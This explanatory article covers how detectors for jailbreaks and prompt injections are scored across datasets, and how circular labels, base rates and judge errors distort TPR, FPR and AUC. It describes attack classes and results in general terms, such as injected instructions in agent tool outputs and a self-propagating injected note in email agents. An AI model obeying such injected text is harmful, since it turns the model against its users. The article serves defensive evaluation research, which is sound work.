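# Reporting detector performance across attack datasets with different labels and base rates

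## What is measured when a detector is tested on several attack datasets?

Large language models take their instructions as plain text, and attackers exploit this in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a product review. Developers train their models to resist both, and many also run a separate program, called a detector, that reads the text going into or out of the model and estimates whether it is an attack. The literature also calls detectors guard models, guardrails and content filters.

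Researchers usually test detectors on several collections of attacks and of harmless text, and they often merge the results into one figure. Most such figures are ratios of simple counts, and the choice of counts matters a good deal.

### Detectors and judges

A detector can screen the user's prompt before the model receives it, or the model's response before the user does. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a deployed system as having a filter at both points. With agents, which are models that call tools such as a mail client or a bank's interface, a detector can also screen the text that each tool returns. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen detectors on these tool outputs. A flagged output is either removed from the agent's context or stops the task until a human steps in, so a false alarm keeps the agent from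 finishing the user's task. *StepGuard*, a guard model from 2026, runs just before the agent executes a tool call.

Most of the detectors in Liu's test are small classifiers, but a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt can do the same work. Liu gave Qwen2.5-7B the user's request together with one tool output, asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. (Liu calls this a judge, though it does a detector's job.)

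A judge, in the usual sense, decides after an attack whether it worked. If a model refuses a jailbreak, the prompt was still an attack, so a good detector flags it and a good judge records that the attack failed. Detector and judge are different roles, but one model can fill both. Xin and colleagues used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as a filter. *WildTeaming at Scale*, a 2024 paper on jailbreaks collected from real chat logs, used it to decide which prompts had drawn a harmful response. Later detector tests often use such verdicts as labels. These labels are circular if they share their source or their errors with the detector under test, and independent if they share neither.

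### Rates from a table of counts

Suppose a dataset holds 100 attacks and 900 benign items, and a detector flags 80 of the attacks and 45 of the benign items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign items | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of items that truly are attacks, is 10%. The true-positive rate (TPR, also known as recall or detection rate) is the flagged share of the attacks, 80/100 = 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the flagged share of the benign items, 45/900 = 5%. Precision runs down the column instead of along the row: of the 125 flagged items 80 are attacks, which makes 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR,

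$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71.$$

Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly, is 93.5%. This is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% that a detector would get by never flagging anything.

TPR uses only the attacks, in the top row of the table, and FPR uses only the benign items, in the row below. Precision, F1 and accuracy use both rows, so adding more benign items of the same kind changes them but not TPR or FPR.

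### Thresholds and AUC

Detectors usually give each item a score, and whoever runs the detector picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. The threshold, together with the resulting TPR and FPR, is the operating point. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the scores on benign prompts, so that about one benign prompt in a hundred would be flagged.

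The choice of threshold can decide the whole result. Liu ran PIGuard, a detector from 2025, on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated set of office and banking tasks. At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections and raised false alarms on 20% of the benign outputs. At a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate, it caught 2.1% of the injections. Even that figure slightly overstates how well it would do in a real deployment, where the threshold has to be chosen in advance, because Liu chose the 1% threshold on the same benign items used in the test.

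AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacks score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and three benign items score 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, giving nine attack-benign pairs. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 score higher than all three benign items, which gives six points. The attack at 0.40 scores lower than the first benign item, ties with the second and scores higher than the third, which adds 1.5 points. The AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

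AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that nobody would use, so it can rise even when detection gets worse at the low FPR a deployed detector needs. In Liu's results, this happened with Sheltron, a small detector that accepts the user's request as an extra input (its makers do not document this use). Supplying the request raised Sheltron's AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%.

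### Attack success rate

Attack success rate (ASR) often stands in the same results tables as TPR, but it measures something else. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big),$$

where the *x*ᵢ are the attack prompts, *f* is the attacked model and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula has no detector in it.

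Xin and colleagues ran AutoDAN, an attack that generates jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, against several unfiltered models. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 17% against Llama 2 7B and 98% against Mistral 7B. Llama Guard, reading only the prompts, flagged 65% of those aimed at Llama 2 and 67% of those aimed at Mistral. The ASR was therefore almost six times as high for Mistral, while the detection rate on prompts was nearly the same for both models. On responses, Llama Guard flagged 28% for Llama 2 and 81% for Mistral. These percentages are calculated over all harmful requests, including those the model refused, and a refusal contains nothing harmful to flag. A detection rate on responses therefore depends partly on the attacked model, unless the researcher first removes the harmless responses.

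ASR depends on the judge as well as the model. Mazeika and colleagues count a request for malicious code as successful if the model clearly attempts to write it, even if the code is broken. For copyrighted text, they require the text itself to appear, and they say this stricter standard explains the low ASR on copyright requests. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used a Llama 3.1 70B judge instructed to count any influence of the injected text as a success and to lean towards "true" when unsure. A stricter judge would presumably have given a lower ASR on the same responses.

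ASR can reflect a detector's performance if the detector is part of the attacked system. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent with a classifier from the company ProtectAI, which read every tool output and aborted the agent whenever it flagged one. The resulting ASR depends on the agent, the detector and the success check together. False alarms can also lower ASR, because an agent that always aborts never carries out an attack. *AgentDojo* therefore also reports utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and found that the classifier's false positives reduced it significantly. *StepGuard* (2026) also reports both ASR and utility.

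### The datasets that recur

Five datasets appear repeatedly in this literature. Most began as tests of models or agents, and detector researchers adapted them later.

- HarmBench is a list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, with no benign items. Its judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, with a separate hash comparison for copyrighted text.
- BIPIA, from Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, plants malicious instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to coding questions. Combining documents, attacks and positions yields 86,250 test prompts.
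- AgentDojo has an agent carry out 97 tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank while injected instructions wait in the tool outputs, for 629 security cases in the original version. Code checks the state of the environment afterwards (did the money move?), so no language model has to judge success.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), holds 262,000 synthetic prompt-response pairs, both harmful and benign, as direct requests and in jailbreak style. Its evaluation set has about 2,000 harmful and 250 benign prompts, all in jailbreak style.
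- NotInject consists of 339 benign prompts containing words typical of injections, such as "ignore". *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced it to measure over-defence, the habit of flagging harmless text because of a trigger word.

A dataset's name on this list does not determine its contents. BIPIA is more like a procedure for building a dataset than a fixed file, and each research group decides how many attacks and clean documents to include. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) has the most uneven mix, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) comes close to it. Biswas split the attacks into those that insert harmful content and those that hijack the model's behaviour, and kept far fewer of each.

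| Version of BIPIA | Attacks | Benign | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* | 175,000 | 1,200 | 99% |
| Fomin | about 14,300 | about 700 | 95% |
| Liu | 2,435 | 1,200 | 67% |
| Biswas, hijacking attacks | 150 | 778 | 16% |
| Biswas, harmful content | 60 | 778 | 7% |

If the detector from the worked example kept its 80% TPR and 5% FPR on every version of BIPIA in the table, its precision would be above 99.9% on the version in the top row and about 55% on the one in the bottom row. Both figures would be called "precision on BIPIA". AgentDojo also varies between papers, though less. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of user task and attack, while the original paper has 629.

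### Datasets with only one class

A dataset for testing detectors can contain only attacks, only benign items, or both. Fomin's benchmark evaluates detectors on 17 datasets, eleven of which contain only one class (six all attacks, five all benign).

On a dataset of attacks alone, accuracy is the TPR. Fomin trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving the test dataset out of training each time. Its accuracy on HarmBench was 42.8%, so it missed more than half the attacks. On a dataset of benign items alone, accuracy is one minus the FPR. The same method scored 99.6% on Dolly, a collection of everyday requests, and wrongly flagged the other 0.4%. The two accuracies measure opposite abilities, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on Dolly.

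AUC is undefined for a dataset that contains only attacks or only benign examples. AUC is the share of attack-benign pairs in which the detector scores the attack higher, and such a dataset has no pairs.

Single-class datasets are still useful. Every flag on NotInject is a false positive, so it isolates that kind of error well, though it is a poor guide to whether a detector catches attacks. Using it, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the false-positive rate of Granite, one of the guard models it compared, rose from 1.77% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.62% on prompts with three. Single-class datasets become a problem when someone wants a single AUC for a detector, because most of the datasets cannot supply one.

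### Pooled scores and macro averages

There are two common ways to combine results from several datasets into one score. A pooled metric merges the items of all datasets and computes the score once, so a dataset with 10,000 items weighs twenty times as much as one with 500. A macro average computes the score within each dataset and takes the plain mean, so every dataset counts equally.

Yi and colleagues report a pooled ASR for BIPIA, which weights each of the five tasks by its number of prompts. For GPT-4, the pooled ASR is 31.0%, close to the plain mean of the five task scores, 29.1%. Both averages are valid, but the choice between them can reverse a ranking. Vicuna-33B is slightly more vulnerable than OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B by the pooled ASR (16.2% against 15.5%) but less vulnerable by the plain mean (17.3% against 19.5%), because OpenAssistant does very badly on the coding task, which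 has the fewest prompts and so the least weight in the pooled ASR.

For the activation classifier, Fomin reports an accuracy of 81.8% over all 105,034 items, a macro average of 80.6% over the 17 datasets, and a pooled AUC of 0.912. Fomin takes the closeness of the two accuracies as evidence that the large datasets do not dominate the result, which seems right as far as size goes. But both averages mix TPRs from the attack-only datasets with 1 − FPR from the benign-only ones, and adding a few more datasets as easy as Dolly would raise both without any change in the classifier. The eleven single-class datasets contribute to the pooled AUC only through pairs of items from different datasets, such as a HarmBench attack and a question about wood. None of the three figures shows how much accuracy varies by dataset, from 42.8% to 99.6%.

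A detector's average score across several attack datasets can represent its performance on each of them when the individual scores are nearly equal. When the scores differ, the average can still be the right number to report if the mix of datasets resembles the traffic the detector will meet, because the weighted average is then the performance its operator would see. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether either condition holds.

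## Where do the labels come from, and when is a label circular?

TPR, FPR and AUC are calculated as if every item were correctly labeled as an attack or benign text, but the labels contain errors. These errors do the most harm when the detector makes the same ones, because its mistakes then count as correct answers.

### Labels from an item's origin

The easiest way to label items is by their source, without reading each one. Everything from a jailbreak collection counts as an attack, and everything from a log of ordinary chats counts as benign.

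In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, a collection from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites, and found that only 938 (35%) fitted their purpose. Most of the rest were role-play scripts for getting a model to write explicit stories. Others were harmful questions with no jailbreak around them, or borderline and benign prompts. The gap is partly due to a difference in definition, because Piet and colleagues wanted universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, and so also discarded jailbreaks that serve a single purpose. JailbreakHub was also not designed for testing detectors.

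Logs of ordinary use contain attacks too. Piet and colleagues took their benign prompts from WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot. They had the model Mistral answer each prompt and ran the answers through OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers were flagged and found 54 jailbreaks.

Texts from different sources also differ in style. In Fomin's eleven single-class datasets, a classifier can get the label right just by recognising which dataset a text came from. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in datasets for testing judges. If one process fixes both an item's label and its surface form, a program can recover the label without understanding the text. On five public label sets, predictors that read only surface form reproduced 55% to 67%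 of the labels, compared with about 50% for guessing between two responses. The effect is modest, and none of the five is an attack dataset. It is also hard to remove. RewardBench, one of the five, has a length control that keeps the preferred response no longer than the rejected one, and as a result the shorter response was the right answer in 59.7% of pairs.

### Labels from rules, judges and people

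A refusal rule counts a jailbreak as successful if the response contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found this to be the second most common method, with a share of 23.1%. The lists vary from paper to paper. One well-known list treats "Hello!" as a sign of refusal but lacks "not legal", so a response that declined only by calling the request "not legal" would count as a successful attack.

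By 2024, according to Ran and colleagues, the most common way to label outputs was to ask a commercial chat model such as GPT-4. Judges differ a good deal in how often they agree with people. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels on 82% of outputs in one setting and 90% in another, while the ShieldLM judge agreed on 69% and 79%. The sampled outputs came from ten experiments, four of which were chosen because their automatic labels looked doubtful, so these judges may do better on ordinary outputs.

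A more thorough method is to label with a panel of models. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for C-SafeQA, a set of 37,660 Chinese queries paired with responses from four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each judged whether a response was safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their verdict became the provisional label. Otherwise, Opus 4.8 reviewed the case and its verdict was used instead. Three safety experts then independently labelled a sample by hand: 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases with three different verdicts. The experts' labels replaced the models' labels for that sample. The final set has 30,116 safe, 7,079 unsafe and 465 disputed responses.

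Human labels usually stand in for the truth, though people need rules and time to produce them. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers who were not subject-matter experts labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, judging the substance of the whole response and ignoring surface cues such as disclaimers. An automated setup of three evaluators agreed with them on 89.0%. In a second round, the team blindly relabelled every item where evaluator and human disagreed. This is sensible quality control, but it biases the revised labels towards the evaluator, because it can correct human errors where the evaluator was right but never revisits items that both got wrong.

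### Labels from observed behaviour

A label can also record something that happened. AgentDojo's own checks work this way, since code looks at whether the money moved. Liu had a different question, whether a given tool output contains injected text, and answered it by differential replay:

1. AgentDojo ships, for each user task, the tool calls that solve it. Liu ran these calls in the clean environment, without any language model, and recorded every output. The 97 tasks gave 339 outputs, all benign because nobody had injected anything.
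2. Liu placed an attack text at every injection point in the task's environment.
3. Liu ran the same tool calls again.
4. Liu compared each new output with the clean output of the same call. An output that differed got the label "injected", and an identical one got the label "benign".

AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a format that breaks long text into lines at new places, so the attack text may no longer appear in one piece. The simpler method of searching the outputs for that text therefore fails.

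Three attack templates gave 3 × 339 = 1,017 outputs, 432 of them injected and 585 benign. A benign output is by definition identical to its clean version, so the 585 benign outputs contain at most 339 different texts. The method also needs tools that return the same output when run again, because a timestamp that changed between runs would cause a clean output to be labeled "injected".

Differential replay shows that the attacker's text reached the output, but not that an agent would obey it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) labels obedience using a chain of three email agents. An injected note asks the first agent to add seven to a ticket number, print the result and pass the procedure on. The first agent's output counts as functional only if the second and third agents both print the right sum for new ticket numbers of their own, so they could not have copied the answer.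 The same 72 attacks produced 19 functional outputs with gpt-6-luna and none with gpt-6.1-sol. Such a label therefore depends on both the attack and the model, and a researcher who changes the model has to label again.

### One dataset, two detectors

A label is circular for a given detector when the two share a source, a feature or their errors. The same label can therefore be circular for one detector and independent for another, so none of these methods is circular in itself.

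*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet et al.) proposes a detector called Active Monitoring, which first runs the model's response through the Moderation API and passes the prompt as benign if the API raises no flag. Otherwise, the detector separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the responses. The same API also decided which WildChat prompts a person read, so by the paper's counts, about 18,500 of the 19,650 benign labels (94%) rest only on the absence of a flag.

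If the API misses a harmful response to a real jailbreak, the prompt keeps its benign label. Active Monitoring will usually miss the jailbreak for the same reason, and this shared error counts as a true negative. Piet and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that takes only the prompt as input. If PromptGuard correctly flags the jailbreak, the result counts as a false positive. Mislabelled jailbreaks are probably rare here, since only 54 of the 1,200 flagged prompts turned out to be jailbreaks.

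Independent labels can also be wrong. But when their errors are unrelated to the detector's, they usually make a good detector look worse than it is, so readers can treat its score as conservative.

### Degrees of circularity

A label is most circular when the detector's own output helps determine it. Testing Llama Guard against the verdicts it gave for *WildTeaming at Scale* would compare it with its own output. If the label is "score above 0.5", the AUC is exactly 1, whatever the texts contain. Active Monitoring is a weaker case because only one component of the detector did the screening. The second round in *AI Security Leaderboard* is weaker still because the evaluator's output only determined which labels people reconsidered.

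A label can also be circular less directly, when it and the detector come from one model family or one training set. HarmBench's judge and the original Llama Guard are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, as Ran and colleagues point out, so it is reasonable to expect them to make some of the same mistakes. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a related bias, which is how far a judge model favours a student model whose training data came from the judge itself or a related model. The average bias was 23.6% when judge and data generator were the same model, 19.3% when the generator had learned from the judge (with the same instructions), 8.9% for two models of one series and 2.8% for different series of one family. The ordering plausibly carries over to detector scores, but the figures can't, because they concern preferences between answers.

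A labelling rule and a detector can also rely on the same surface features, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, labelled model outputs with simple rules, one for refusals and one for harmful or instruction-like text. They then tested a detector that weights the words in an output (TF-IDF features with logistic regression). "Unfortunately" and "can not" lowered its jailbreak score, while "start by" and "here are" raised it. None of the 50 strongest jailbreak features was an explicitly harmful term. One plain refusal got a high score because it then offered help with the words "here are some resources". The rules and the detector both rely on the language of refusal and instruction, so both can miss a harmful answer written in another style.

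Xiao gives this case a formal definition. Let *B* be the behaviour that matters, *C* the label that stands in for it and *φ* a surface statistic, such as the overlap between two texts. The evaluation is contaminated if the detector's score is a non-decreasing function of *φ*, if researchers score it against *C*, and if

$$\mathrm{Corr}(\varphi, C) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \neq B) > 0.$$

So the label must vary with the detector's feature and must sometimes be wrong about the behaviour. The definition doesn't require the score to be too high. Xiao's test case is DonkeyRail, a text-similarity detector whose published test labels match a fixed role-play phrase. The surviving records can't show whether DonkeyRail meets every condition, because they contain no labels for the behaviour itself.

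The loosest tie between a detector and its labels is a shared definition. Active Monitoring looks for universal jailbreaks and labels its data by the same definition. Nearly 1,150 WildChat prompts drew a flagged response but kept their benign label because they contained no universal jailbreak. A filter designed to catch all harmful exchanges would flag many of these prompts, and those flags would be counted as false positives even though they were correct by the filter's own definition. This is not a problem for an operator who wants to catch only universal jailbreaks, but it matters when someone ranks the two detectors.

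### Older names for the same problem

In medical research, the most direct form of circularity is called incorporation bias. A study of a diagnostic test compares it with a reference standard, the best available verdict on who is ill. If doctors use the test's result to reach that verdict, the test is partly being compared with itself. Whiting and colleagues covered this problem in QUADAS, a 2003 checklist that Xiao cites as the background to the term. A later version, QUADAS-2, reproduced in *Records Needed for Orthodontic Diagnosis and Treatment Planning*, includes questions about whether the people who interpreted the reference standard did so without knowing the test result, and whether all patients received the same reference standard. Few detector papers answer the second question.

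Xiao borrows the term "criterion contamination" from psychometrics. One of Xiao's examples is a study by Li and colleagues of language models that estimate depression. Some of the models used the diagnostic interview that also produced the clinical score, and others used interviews about a person's life. The first group did better on the clinical score but had no such advantage on an independent questionnaire.

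Malware research is perhaps the nearest parallel, since detectors' verdicts become labels there too. The AVClass tool assigns a malicious file to a family by combining the verdicts of antivirus programs, and the AVClass paper evaluated it on reference labels that drew on related antivirus evidence. The MOTIF dataset takes its family labels from experts' threat reports instead, and AVClass was substantially less accurate on them. Xiao points out that MOTIF is also a different collection of files, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

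### Training overlap and policy disagreement

A detector can score too well on a dataset whose labels are independent of it if it saw the items in training. PIGuard was trained on inputs from BIPIA, whose labels are independent of PIGuard because they record whether someone inserted an attack into the text. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the opening characters of each BIPIA attack. The search finds only exact copies, so it gives a lower bound on the overlap.

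Relabelling distinguishes circular labels from memorised items. If a perfect annotator relabelled every item, a score that depended on circular labels would change, but one that depended on memorised items would not, so addressing memorisation requires new test items.

Annotators can also disagree without either making a mistake. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six jailbreak evaluators that use different definitions of success. The study gave the same underlying model to every evaluator that needs one, so that differences in the results would come from the evaluation methods. Translation is a typical point of dispute. Under Yang and colleagues' rubric, a faithful translation of harmful content is unsafe unless the response clearly frames it as criticism or analysis. An annotator who considers translation a neutral service would label the same response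 safe.

The rule that decides a label may be missing from the text. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases with identical requests, records and replies, where an outside policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A detector given only the text must give both cases the same label, so it gets exactly half of them right. Giving the detector the policy would help, but independent labelling would not.

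### Mixed labels

Circular and independent labels can end up in the same score in two ways. The simpler way is by combining whole datasets that were labeled differently. Suppose someone tests Llama Guard on AgentDojo outputs with replay labels and on chat responses labeled by HarmBench's judge. The replay labels have no connection to Llama Guard, but the judge shares Llama Guard's base model. Reporting a score for each dataset avoids mixing the two kinds of label.

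A single dataset can also mix independent and circular labels, and reporting results by dataset doesn't separate them. If a guard model trained on GPT-5.5's verdicts were tested on C-SafeQA, the experts' labels would be independent of it, but those that rest on the three-model panel would be partly circular. The experts checked most of the cases in which all three models disagreed but only a fifth of the unanimous ones, so the independent labels are concentrated among the hard cases. If all three models make the same mistake, there is a four in five chance that no expert checks it. The fields that Yang and colleagues list for their public records include the final label but not who set it, so outside researchers can't score the two groups separately.

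*JailbreaksOverTime* takes its attacks from a website where users vetted and rated jailbreaks and from prompts that its authors checked by hand, but most of its benign labels depend on the Moderation API. Active Monitoring's TPR is therefore measured mainly against independent labels, while its FPR is measured mainly against circular ones.

### Classifying a dataset and a detector

Five questions are enough to place most pairs:

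1. Did the detector, or a part of it, set any labels or choose which items a person checked?
2. Do the detector and the label source share a base model, or did one learn from the other's verdicts?
3. Does the labelling rule rely on the same words or features as the detector?
4. Did the same people define the target for both?
5. Are the answers the same for every item?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, the labels are circular, or mixed if the answer is yes only for some items. If only the fourth answer is yes, the labels are usable as long as the reader knows the definition.

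| | AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard | *JailbreaksOverTime*, Active Monitoring | Luo and Gowda's outputs, word-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector set or screened labels | No | Yes, most benign ones | No |
| 2. Shared model or training | No | Yes, the Moderation API | Yes, it learned from the rules' labels |
| 3. Shared features | No | Yes, the API's flags | Yes, refusal and instruction phrases |
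| 4. Shared definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Same for every item | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labels are | Independent | Mixed | Circular |

The hardest question to answer is often whether a detector was trained on verdicts from the models that labelled the test set. Yang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 on C-SafeQA, whose labels came from a panel with no Meta models, so the labels appear independent of the detector. But a guard model's makers may have trained it on verdicts from GPT or Gemini models, and outsiders can rule this out only if the training data is public. Of the fifteen detectors in Liu's test, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough for an audit.

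## How far can circular labels distort a detector's score?

A judge that mislabels one item in ten can make a good detector look mediocre or perfect, depending on which items the judge gets wrong. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, they lower AUC by an amount we can calculate exactly with a short formula. If the detector makes the same mistakes, AUC can rise, and we can't tell from the labels alone by how much.

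### Errors unrelated to the score

Let *a* be the share of items labelled as attacks that are really benign, and *b* the share of items labelled benign that are really attacks. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a relation that rearranges to

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

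The formula comes from counting pairs. AUC compares a random item labelled "attack" with a random item labelled "benign", and either label may be wrong. For a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 and *a* = *b* = 0.1, the pairs divide as follows.

| Item labelled "attack" is really | Item labelled "benign" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the item labelled "attack" scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
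| an attack | benign | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.7695 |
| an attack | an attack | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0450 |
| benign | benign | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0450 |
| benign | an attack | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The products add up to 0.86. The formula holds only if, among both attacks and benign items, the mislabelled ones have the same score distribution as the rest. This is true when an annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button, but probably not when a judge mislabels the hard cases.

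As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, errors of this kind don't change which of two detectors has the higher AUC on a given dataset, apart from sampling error. But they shrink the gap between detectors. With *a* = *b* = 0.1, a true difference of 0.05 shows up as 0.04, so a researcher needs more items to detect it. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives the same straight-line relation between true and observed AUC and uses it to train classifiers on bad labels.

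Comparisons between datasets are less safe, because *a* and *b* depend on the base rate even when the labeller is equally careful everywhere. Suppose it gets 5% of attacks and 5% of benign items wrong. Among 1,000 items with a base rate of 10%, it labels 95 attacks and 45 benign items as attacks, so *a* is 45/140, or 32%. Menon and colleagues give the general conversion, which yields these values for a detector with a true AUC of 0.95:

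| Base rate | *a* | *b* | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 84% | 0.05% | 0.57 |

AUC is unaffected by the base rate only when the labels are correct. If the labels are slightly wrong, the same detector can look excellent on one dataset and nearly useless on another with a different base rate.

### How wrong real judges are

The values of *a* and *b* are sometimes well above 10%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 model responses. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the majority vote was "harmful" for about 270 responses, and *a* and *b* can be calculated from these figures. The last column gives the AUC that a response detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would get against each judge's labels if the judge's errors were unrelated to the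 detector's scores.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | *a* | *b* | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 17% | 2% | 0.86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 19% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 6% | 41% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 11% | 44% | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5-7B is almost always right when it labels a response harmful, but two fifths of the responses it labels benign are actually harmful.

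### Errors that the detector shares

Suppose we test a detector that gives only two scores, high and low, on 100 attacks and 100 benign items. It gives the high score to 90 of the attacks and 10 of the benign items, so its true AUC is 0.90. A judge labels the items and gets ten of each class wrong.

With the judge's accuracy held fixed, the observed AUC depends on which items the judge mislabels. If its errors are random, the AUC is about 0.82, which matches the formula. If it mislabels only items that the detector got right, the AUC is 0.80. If it mislabels exactly the twenty items that the detector got wrong, the AUC is 1.00.

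A good detector makes few mistakes, so nearly every random label error falls on an item it got right. This means random errors lower its score almost as much as the most unfavourable errors would. A researcher who finds that a judge agrees with people on 90% of items has therefore learned little about whether the judge's labels make the score too high or too low.

Real labelling errors are often biased in one direction. The best evidence comes from tests of hallucination detectors, which try to spot false statements in a model's answers. Researchers usually label the answers automatically, by comparing them with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that this can conflate whether the reference supports everything in the answer with whether the answer is true. A correct answer that adds a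 true detail missing from the reference is true but not fully supported.

One study compared human truth labels for 900 answers with labels from text-overlap measures, an entailment model and seven language-model judges. Many of the automatic methods had strongly one-sided errors. Asking the judges whether an answer was factually correct, rather than whether the reference supported it, improved agreement with people and made the errors less one-sided for most combinations of judge and answering model. The study did not test detectors, but label errors concentrated on detailed answers would presumably favour any detector whose score rises with length or detail.

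A poor labelling rule can also hide a detector's signal. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) ran four hallucination detectors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and got AUCs of 0.69 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the labels came from a rule based on shared words, and the detectors' scores were only weakly related to those labels. The paper calls this "a labeler failure, not a detector failure". That is plausible, but the two datasets differed in their questions as well as their labelling.

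### A perfect score against the wrong label

Xiao proves that a detector can have an AUC of 1 against a proxy label and any AUC from 0 to 1 against the behaviour that matters. The proof constructs such a case:

1. Each item has two independent random numbers, *S* and *U*, both uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The detector's score is *S*.
3. The proxy label is "attack" if *S* is above ½. Every item labelled "attack" then scores higher than every item labelled "benign", so the AUC against the proxy is 1.
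4. Pick a number *t* between 0 and 1. An item's true label equals its proxy label if *U* is at most *t*, and is the opposite otherwise.

A share *t* of the true attacks now has scores in the upper half, and the rest have scores in the lower half. For benign items the shares are reversed. A random attack lies in the upper half and a random benign item in the lower half with probability *t*², and then the attack scores higher. The reverse has probability (1 − *t*)², and then the attack scores lower. In the remaining cases both items are in the same half, and each is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

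$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} = t^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2t(1-t) = t.$$

At *t* = 0.5 the detector is no better than chance. At *t* = 0 it ranks every attack below or level with every benign item, yet still scores perfectly against the proxy labels. At *t* = 1 the true and proxy labels would coincide, so Xiao instead defines the true attacks there as the items with *S* above ¾. A quarter of the proxy labels are then wrong, but the AUC is 1 against both sets of labels, which shows that wrong labels can leave the score unchanged.

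The correlation *r* between the two labels also describes this family. The true label is the proxy label flipped with probability (1 − *r*)/2, regardless of the score, so the true AUC is (1 + *r*)/2. A correlation of 0.8 means that one label in ten is flipped and gives an AUC of 0.9, while a correlation of 0 gives 0.5. This is the label-noise formula with the roles exchanged, so that the proxy is the clean label and the true label is its noisy copy.

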